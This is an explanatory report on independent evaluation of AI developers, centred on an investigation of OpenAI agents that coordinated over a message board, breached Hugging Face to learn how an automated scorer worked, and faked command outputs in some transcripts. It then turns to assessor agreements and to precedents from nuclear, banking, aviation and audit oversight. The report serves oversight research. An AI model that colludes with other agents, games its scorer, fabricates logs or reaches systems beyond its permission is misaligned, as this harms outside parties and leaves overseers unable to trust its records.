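Two METR staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigated the Hugging Face breach with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain that OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. It gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. (A transcript records what an agent did in one run, along with the reasoning it wrote down on the way.)

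A search like that can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. In its drafts, the team pointed out these gaps, and OpenAI invited it back twice in August. By the last visit, OpenAI had supplied another 1,196 transcripts from every run that a simple search linked to the agents' main message board. Some of these overlapped with the first set. The team traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts were incomplete, so the team held records of only a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity there.

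This counts in favour of voluntary access. OpenAI admitted the team and answered its complaints about missing data within three weeks, while the company's own inquiry was still going on, though no law required it to do either. The team also received 1.2 million entries from the message board and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR took no fee, though OpenAI supplied the $400,000 worth of computing.

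The access still had limits. The team could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to request each dataset. It also could not query the internal prototype that did most of the damage. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, so its own researchers could not use it either.

#### What the team found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The team also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, which corrects the simpler account that they broke in to steal solutions. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the required answers anyway, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, a check OpenAI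 had never switched on.

The team found that agents had faked the recorded output of some commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who takes alerts or logs directly from a company's systems removes the risk that staff have edited them, but may still have to check whether a model has.

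It is hard to say how much of this the public would have learned without outsiders. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, which drew partly on the team's work. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, credited the outsiders with revealing the scale of the incident. He was not a neutral witness, because he wrote the post after OpenAI had dismissed him, but he had seen the work from the inside.

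#### What the team could not ask

Before the work began, OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated.

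The questions limited the review more than the dates did. Greenblatt (2026), a short summary for Redwood, gave the period as 7–13 July, as press accounts did. According to the full report, OpenAI set the start at 26 June, so the period included the alert of 27 June. But none of the seven questions concerned what OpenAI's staff had done, so the outside team had no mandate to ask why the on-call team let the run continue. Almost all the transcripts the outside team read also dated from 7 July or later.

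The agreement also excluded the question of whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI itself disclosed some of that pattern at Black Hat, a security conference, where it said its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and had continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July. The outsiders could examine neither claim. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court may reject that allegation, but the public could not have learned from an inquiry into one incident whether there were 79 others.

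More time would also have helped. If all three investigators had worked all six days, each would have had to read about 70 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, though about 5 per cent of the attacking agents had run on the same model. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it had lied but doubted they would have noticed if it had. A rival company's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to let its most sensitive transcripts pass through a competitor's systems.

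#### What the team could print

The team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the team paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context on how it had trained and used the prototype. The team stated at the top of the public report that, beyond the redactions it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the team's conclusions.

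OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the team changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. Readers will find these changes harder to judge than redactions, because the published report doesn't mark them. Many were probably fair corrections, since OpenAI knew its own systems better than the team could.

These terms were generous for the time. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that when METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary with redactions that the evaluators could not independently disclose. The Indian Express described a contract, seen by Reuters, that required an evaluator to get the developer's consent before publishing confidential information, which can include nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company.

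### OpenAI's four agreements

The agreements of 16 November allow outside assessors more access to OpenAI than a typical pre-release test does. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders evaluate early versions of its models. The new assessors may also receive source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment.

The terms in the table come from statements by OpenAI and the evaluators, most of them quoted or reported by Mowshowitz, Boise State Public Radio, ITPro and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A dash marks a point those statements leave open. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results.

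| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Four months | — | Six weeks; the two sides intend about eight more in early 2027 | — |
| **Scope** | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
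| **Systems open** | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant code and training data; monitoring systems | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records for that run | Selected models; alignment tests and results; safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| **Contact with staff** | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | — | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | — |
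| **Payment** | — | None, under METR's standing policy | None | — |
| **Redaction** | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Confidential information |
| **Publication** | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | Findings, except on models used only inside OpenAI | Findings as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

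#### Apollo's rules on staff and attestation

Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim is specific enough for Apollo to contradict, so the assessment is more useful than a general verdict on safety.

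OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically hard, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI decides whether a document contains a trade secret, and Apollo can't check that decision without reading the document. Apollo can at least report which questions it couldn't assess.

Apollo may hold substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before continuing. An engineer who had seen a colleague ignore an alert therefore could not tell Apollo in confidence unless OpenAI had already approved that engineer. OpenAI told NPR, in a report that Boise State Public Radio carried, that assessors can ask to speak to others, but that doesn't help when they don't know whom to ask for.

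A second rule governs what Apollo may publish from these conversations. Suppose an approved engineer says that a monitoring tool failed for a week in August. Apollo would then have two ways to use the information:

1. It could establish the failure independently, for instance from the tool's own records, if its agreed access includes them.
2. It could ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, which is an official statement confirming the fact.

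If Apollo can't find independent evidence and OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo must leave the failure out. It may still disclose that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is reasonable in that an employee's casual remark may be wrong. But a reader who learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm something can't tell whether it was a rumour or a serious fault. The rule would work better if an independent third party could hear both sides and decide.

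#### METR's proposal and what it got

In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at a developer, to understand the worst that the developer's agents might plausibly do. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that investigators would ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face breach as an example.

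OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one training run, its largest so far, which is a sensible place to start. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, design its own experiments and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. But even if METR found every fault in the run, it would not know whether the same faults had caused incidents elsewhere in the company, a question the July agreement also left out.

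The two sides have also provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope when OpenAI made the announcement.

#### Goodfire's different job

Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models to help its researchers find and correct unwanted behaviour during training. This may make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing, because Goodfire is not checking a claim by OpenAI against a standard. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though the company could become a takeover target again.

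### How far this falls short of an employee's access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She told NPR that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. "They tell you what you're missing," she said of interviews with employees. An assessor that can read only the documents it requests can also miss things, because it can't request a document it doesn't know exists.

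Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, called METR's assignment "extremely narrow", but he thinks the agreements are reasonable collaborations if they lead to broader ones. Mowshowitz's more damaging criticism is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check was the first task Amodei gave embedded evaluators in September, and it is the kind that auditors can do most reliably.

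Two of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October think the company is retreating from Altman's promise to give outside auditors employee-level access. Mikita Balesni recalled that auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week there. Given that promise, he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

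Lama Ahmad, the head of frontier assurance at OpenAI, replied that the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools OpenAI's researchers use. A spokesperson added that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. According to ITPro, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, which did not require employee-level access.

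Some of the gap exists because there are no agreed standards for how long an assessor should stay or how to word a redaction clause. But Altman had already chosen the standard for access, and OpenAI knows what its employees can see. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a frontier developer can go further. CNA reported that the six METR staff at Anthropic have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can also publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

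Even these terms kept important evidence from the public. When METR reported in November on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR still published its judgement that Anthropic's public risk report understated the pace, but other researchers could not examine all the evidence.

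OpenAI's promise to deepen access deserves some weight because the company expanded the Hugging Face inquiry when the team asked. A good early test will come in 2027, when Transluce hopes to return with broader access, including information on how test results affect model release decisions. Transluce cannot require OpenAI to allow that visit.

### The October dismissals

The July investigation also caused friction among OpenAI's staff. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made him the team's main contact.

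On 1 September, The Information claimed that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Balesni said its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see staff's conversations with him on Signal, a messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang.

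The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had done wrong. Korbak said managers told him verbally, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denies.

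Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

OpenAI holds that all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote in a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' public letter. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company gave no more specific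 reason. The spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. It may have good legal reasons for withholding it, and any company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from helping evaluators even if they were justified. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues now feared speaking to outside organisations. His claim is second-hand, and he has a grievance, but the fear would be understandable, since an employee who knows only that a colleague lost his job over his contact with METR has reason to avoid METR.

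Korbak wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Apollo's list of approved employees partly does this, since those on it can show that OpenAI authorised them to talk, but it gives other employees more reason not to talk.

### What evaluators say about the pressure

Evaluators have themselves said that they depend on AI companies for access. Rif Saurous of METR spoke of "soft pressure", and others told Bauer-Kahan that they wanted to be given access again. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Bauer-Kahan asked what they were "avoiding saying in order to continue to gain access and contracts". Neither she nor Saurous gave an example.

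The Hugging Face investigators gave the most specific testimony. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they worried a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They disclosed that these considerations affected "judgment calls" they made while drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

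METR took no fee, so the footnote confirms that an evaluator can feel this pressure without being paid. The investigators feared that companies would stop inviting any outside evaluators, not just METR, and that fear could lead a conscientious evaluator to hold back for the sake of the public. Choosing more honest people would not remove this incentive, but a legal right of access would, because a developer offended by one report would still have to admit the next investigator.

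All this is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show that any evaluator changed a finding. The team published embarrassing details about OpenAI's agents, and METR later contradicted Anthropic's public account of its own progress. To find out whether pressure had softened a report, someone would have to compare its drafts with the published version or ask a second team to analyse the same evidence. The researchers in Gujarat could measure auditors' bias because they had sent people to repeat the readings. Under the present agreements, a second team would need the developer's permission.

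### Testing without sharing secrets

Better technology could remove some of the reasons developers give for restricting access. In a double-blind test, the evaluator keeps its questions secret, so the developer can't prepare the model for them. The developer keeps the model's inner workings secret, so the evaluator has no weights to steal or leak. AVERI has tried this approach with Google's Gemini.

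Double-blind testing protects the integrity of a test, but the developer still has to agree to the test and supply the right model. A model might also recognise that it is being tested, even if its developer has never seen the questions. Nor can a double-blind test show how a company behaves. The Hugging Face investigators reached their findings by reading records and questioning staff, and they could not have tested the main model because OpenAI had already deactivated it.

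## Whether inspectors stationed inside a company stay independent

Evaluators who spend months inside a developer learn things that a short visit wouldn't reveal, but they also get to know the people they may have to criticise. Embedding at AI companies is too new for anyone to know whether such familiarity makes evaluators lenient. Three American arrangements have lasted much longer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at nuclear plants, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has placed examiners in the offices of large banks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on Boeing's own employees for some of the checks an aircraft must pass before it can fly passengers.

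| | Nuclear resident inspectors | New York Fed examiners | Boeing's delegated employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | The NRC | The New York Fed | Boeing |
| **Source of pay** | Fees that the NRC charges operators | The Fed's own income, mainly interest on its investments | Boeing |
| **What they can see** | The plant and its records, by law | The bank's records, by law | Boeing's designs, tests and aircraft, as employees |
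| **What they can order** | Little themselves, but the NRC can fine an operator or shut a plant | Little themselves, but the Fed can order changes and impose penalties | They can withhold an approval |
| **Length of posting** | Up to 10 years, raised from 7 in 2025 | Set by the New York Fed, not the bank | No fixed limit |
| **What went wrong** | Many inspectors felt poorly supported | Examiners deferred to banks before the 2008 crisis | The FAA accused Boeing of putting pressure on them |

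### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC's predecessor began a trial of resident inspectors in 1974. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. NRC policy is to assign two inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. At least one of them, or a substitute, should be there every weekday. Inspectors must also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site during nights, weekends or holidays, at times the operator can't predict.

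Once resident inspectors meet a nuclear plant's security and radiation-safety requirements, federal regulations entitle them to immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's. Amodei and Altman promised evaluators something similar, but a nuclear operator can't withdraw access if it dislikes a report. In *Trump has undermined the agency*, Nilsen (2026) reported that an NRC staff member told CNN inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems.

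#### Money and shares

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover as much of its budget as practicable through fees, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), and it bills each plant for the work inspectors do there. An operator therefore pays for its own inspection, as in the client-pays model, but it can't choose or replace the inspectors.

The agency also bans certain employees from owning shares or other securities in listed nuclear companies. Within about a year, 11 employees reported that they had broken this rule. In the investigations it completed, the inspector general found no evidence that the employees had done substantial work on matters involving those companies, and the NRC made them sell the securities. These cases don't show how many others broke the rule without reporting it.

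#### Limits on familiarity

The NRC limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant. The limit was once five years, which the NRC (1997) thought had probably helped to keep inspectors objective. The NRC later raised it to seven years and, in September 2025, approved ten. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) attributes the latest change to continued difficulty in filling the posts. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) explains that inspectors live near the plants they oversee, so the old limit forced them to move at least every seven years.

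The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* sets out other safeguards. Inspectors must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, which lets them see how other operators work. Managers must assess each inspector's objectivity every year, checking for both partiality and antagonism towards an operator. They also ask operators for feedback. This can expose an unfair inspector, but it lets an operator complain about a strict one, so managers have to check whether each complaint is valid.

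The NRC's staff concluded, perhaps optimistically, that the existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity during longer postings. In its review of 2025, the NRC (2026) gave a red rating, the worst of three, to "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". This measure presumably tracks the week that inspectors spend elsewhere. If so, the NRC extended postings in a year when it missed its own standard for one of those safeguards.

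The inspector general also investigated a complaint about an inspector who completed a posting at one plant, spent several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its operator, and then became a resident inspector at a neighbouring plant run by the same company. It found no breach of policy but criticised the NRC for inconsistent guidance on how long inspectors could stay. A later report by the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) did not substantiate a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed violations found by inspectors. These results are mildly reassuring, but the investigators examined individual complaints rather than repeating a sample of inspections, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat, so they could easily have missed ordinary leniency.

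#### Influence above the inspectors

The inspector general found clearer signs of industry influence among senior managers. In August 2019, NRC managers met privately with nuclear industry representatives and discussed the technical details of a safety question that was still under review. The representatives asked the agency to stop a series of experiments on electrical faults that can cause fires, and an NRC manager halted the experiments the same day. The manager agreed with the representatives that the test procedures were inadequate, but the NRC later ran the experiments under essentially the same procedures, at an extra cost of about $377,000.

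Inspectors also depend on managers to support them against an operator. Only about half of the inspectors surveyed for the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Survey of NRC's Support Provided to Resident Inspectors* (2014) felt they had adequate support, according to Lochbaum's *Supporting the Nuclear Front Line* (2015).

In 2026 the NRC approved changes that cut the resources for safety inspections by about 38 per cent and for security inspections by half, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. The agency argued that plants had improved since 2000 and that some inspections found very little. It will keep at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, told CNN that political influence over a regulator can put a whole country at risk. Even honest resident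 inspectors can't make up for all the specialist inspections that the agency no longer carries out.

### Bank examiners in New York

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the bank had failed to foresee the financial crisis. Beim had unlimited access, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), and his confidential report later became public.

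Some examiners had offices inside the banks they supervised. Their work depended on staying on good terms with bankers, and they often thought a "non-confrontational style" would help, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. An examiner who needed a banker to explain complicated trades had a reason to avoid arguing with that banker. Beim's report described "excessive deference" to the banks and a reluctance to press them to change.

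The examiners had a legal right to the banks' records. The same right would protect METR from exclusion after a harsh report, but the New York experience suggests that an evaluator would still depend on the company's goodwill, because a law that makes a company hand over documents can't make its engineers explain which ones matter.

Familiarity was only one reason examiners deferred to banks. Some of the people Beim interviewed blamed examiners' lack of seniority and training. *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (CU Times, 2014) reported that others described how demoralising it was when a bank complained about an examiner and senior managers offered too little support. These interviews are imperfect evidence because they took place after the crisis, when examiners had reason to blame their superiors, and they can't show that stricter examiners would have prevented it. But the New York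 Fed commissioned the study itself, so its critical findings are hard to dismiss as the work of a hostile outsider.

#### The Segarra case

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011, after Beim's review, and examined the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change this finding and that the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 because she refused. She had secretly recorded some of her meetings, and journalists published extracts in 2014.

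The New York Fed said it had fired her for her performance, not her findings, and rejected her allegations about the integrity of its supervision. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account of the firing was right. Dudley and Beim testified at *Senate Hearing 113-570* after the recordings came out.

The case doesn't prove that Goldman had captured its examiners. Even by Segarra's account, she stayed independent while working at the bank, and the pressure came from her own managers at the New York Fed. Rotating examiners between banks would not have solved that problem.

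### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises a unit within the manufacturer to do some of the work, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing, employees in this unit check designs and aircraft against the FAA's rules and can grant certain approvals on its behalf. They answer to the FAA for these decisions, but Boeing pays them and their careers are there.

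FAA officials are supposed to supervise the unit. *Inspector General report says Boeing shielded key 737 Max details from FAA*, a pilots' forum discussion that reproduces a press report, puts the number of FAA staff overseeing Boeing's 1,500 delegated employees at 42, or one for about every 36 employees.

The weaknesses of this arrangement drew attention after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing had withheld key information about MCAS from the FAA (Claims Journal, 2020). It also found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the system until after the first crash.

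The inspector general also concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were "adequately independent". The FAA alleged in one case that Boeing had set up the unit improperly and had put undue pressure on members or interfered with their work, and in another that it had applied similar pressure during an aircraft inspection. HSToday reported that Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle both cases. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that engineers with specialist knowledge had gone unheard and that production staff on the 737 MAX had worked under "relentless" schedule pressure.

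None of this shows that pressure on a delegated employee caused the crashes. An independent inspector could also have missed the danger of MCAS if Boeing had withheld the same information. But an employee who suspects a problem has more to lose by raising it than an outsider does, because the managers whose schedule would suffer also influence their pay and promotion.

A cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors gave conflicting readings didn't work on many Boeing aircraft. Boeing knew this for more than a year and told its customers only after the first crash, according to a letter from DeFazio and Larsen, two leaders of the House transportation committee. The FAA took no action against the delegated employees because they had followed their approved process. An AI evaluator could likewise do exactly what its contract requires and leave a known fault unreported.

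Congress responded in 2020 with a law that allows larger penalties and strengthens the FAA's oversight. The following year, the inspector general still thought much work remained, as Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA was still struggling to handle allegations of undue pressure at Boeing.

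### When two supervisors examine the same bank

Case studies can't show how lenient a supervisor is, because nobody knows what a stricter one would have found at the same company. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by studying American banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining. The law sets the schedule, so a bank can't choose the more lenient supervisor in a bad year.

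The study covered state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010. Supervisors examined each bank every 12 or 18 months, depending on its size and condition, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Each examination produced a rating from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest), and the main analysis used banks rated 3 or better. The researchers compared the ratings that the two kinds of supervisor gave the same bank.

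*Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors also upgraded banks more often, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. Banks whose state supervisors were relatively lenient were more likely to get into severe trouble later, so the difference probably arose because state supervisors missed or excused real weaknesses, not because federal supervisors were too harsh.

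Agarwal and colleagues attributed the gap to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks.

This is stronger evidence than the three cases because it compares supervisors of the same bank. But it measures closeness to a local economy, which is different from having a desk in the company's office. The result is still a warning about state-assigned auditing. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and California's officials have reason to care about the jobs and tax revenue the companies provide. Alternating state and federal auditors would let officials compare the two, though with so few developers they would need many years of results.

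### What went with independence

Three cases cannot show what keeps inspectors independent, because the arrangements differ in several ways at once and operate in different industries. Investigators also examined Boeing and the New York Fed after disasters, when they were more likely to look for pressure and deference. The cases and the banking study still give some guidance on the following features.

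Boeing's delegated employees had the weakest protection, since the company they were checking controlled their careers. But public employment doesn't guarantee independence. The New York Fed's examiners worked for a public institution and still deferred to banks.

The nuclear industry pays for its inspectors through fees, while the New York Fed's examiners did not depend on fees from banks. Yet Beim found more deference among the Fed's examiners than investigations found among nuclear inspectors. Whether a company can withhold an inspector's pay seems to matter more than who provides the money, which fits the evidence from Chile's vehicle testers.

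The NRC believes that limiting the length of inspectors' postings helps, but the evidence is thin, and the effect of extending the limit to ten years will take time to appear. Rotation also means losing knowledge when an inspector leaves. The NRC reduces this loss by letting a new inspector start up to 12 months before the old one leaves, or up to six months before for a senior inspector.

An inspector who finds a problem needs to be able to escalate it to someone with authority to act. The New York examiners and many of the nuclear inspectors complained of weak support from their superiors, and Segarra's dispute was with hers. This suggests that an agency should protect its inspectors from its own managers as well as from the companies, for example by letting them put disagreements on record.

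### What a contracted evaluator lacks

METR's team at Anthropic has an outside employer and outside funding, so it is better protected than Boeing's delegated employees. Accenture also has its own management, but Anthropic pays for its evaluation. Neither has the legal position of a nuclear inspector:

- The developer can decline to renew the contract, while a nuclear operator can't send an inspector away.
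- The developer can restrict contact with staff, as OpenAI did in its November agreement with Apollo Research.
- No regulator has a duty to act on the evaluator's findings. METR can publish a warning, but it can't refer the problem to an agency that must respond.
- No law limits how long an evaluator may stay with one developer or requires a break before it returns.

Limits on postings are less urgent for Apollo's four-month visit than for a permanent team. They would also be hard to apply in such a small field. If METR had to replace its team at Anthropic regularly, it would soon run short of qualified candidates. The companies' idea of barring evaluators from working at two developers at once would worsen the shortage. It would protect secrets, but it would also prevent evaluators from seeing how another site works, as NRC inspectors must do each year.

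Contracted evaluators also have no equivalent of an inspector general. Much of what the public knows about weaknesses in nuclear inspection and aircraft certification comes from officials with the authority to investigate the regulators. If an embedded evaluator's manager softened a finding to protect the relationship with a developer, no public official would be responsible for discovering it.

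## Whether government accreditation keeps auditors honest

Nobody oversees the evaluators now working inside AI companies, and supporters of accreditation want an official body to do so. But such a body may do little more than grant a title. Credit rating agencies, for example, overrated mortgage securities despite being officially recognised. There is more evidence about two other groups of officially recognised auditors, the accountants who audit American public companies and the organisations that certify medical devices in Europe.

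### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy trading company Enron. State boards licensed Andersen's accountants, and the profession had written standards on independence. Enron concealed debts and losses in partnerships that its executives ran. In November 2001 it admitted overstating its profits by nearly $600 million over four years, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month.

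Andersen had several of the conflicts that AI evaluators have today. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In early 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Andersen's staff worked permanently from Enron's headquarters. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

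When Enron collapsed, the accounting profession policed itself mainly through peer review, in which one firm checked another's work. Deloitte reviewed the auditing practice of Andersen, Enron's auditor, and gave it a clean report at about the same time. The reviewers were competitors who would soon need a favourable review themselves, which is a warning for AI evaluators who hope to regulate one another.

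Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then Andersen had almost no business left. The risk of losing everything in a scandal had not made Andersen strict with Enron.

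### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

In July 2002, weeks after another Andersen client, WorldCom, disclosed a multibillion-dollar accounting fraud, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The SEC's *Modernizing Audit Firm Quality Control Standards* explains that the Act responded both to fraud by companies and to audit firms that had failed as gatekeepers. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the SEC's supervision, to do what peer review had not. The main rules are these:

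- A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company that reports to the SEC.
- PCAOB inspectors read the firm's files on a sample of its audits. They do so every year if the firm audits more than 100 such companies, and at least every three years if it audits 100 or fewer.
- An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial systems, carry out its internal audits or sell it various other services.
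- The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years.
- A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm in the past year. California's legislators dropped a similar restriction from AB 1405.
- The PCAOB can fine auditors, suspend them or bar them from the work.
- Public companies pay for the PCAOB through a levy based on their market value.

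The levy funds the regulator, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The Act moved those decisions from executives to a committee of independent directors, but a company can keep the same audit firm for decades as long as the lead partner changes. The European Union generally makes listed companies change firms after ten years. Congress thus kept the client-pays model and added checks around it, much as the FRONTIER Act would do for AI.

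Inspectors mainly check whether the auditor had enough evidence to justify its opinion when it signed. The firm sees a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to contest it. The PCAOB must then publish the results, but it keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality control secret for 12 months and releases them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems. The PCAOB's *Looking to the Future* describes this secrecy as an incentive for firms to improve. In September 2026, the PCAOB released withheld parts of two older reports because the problems hadn't been fixed.

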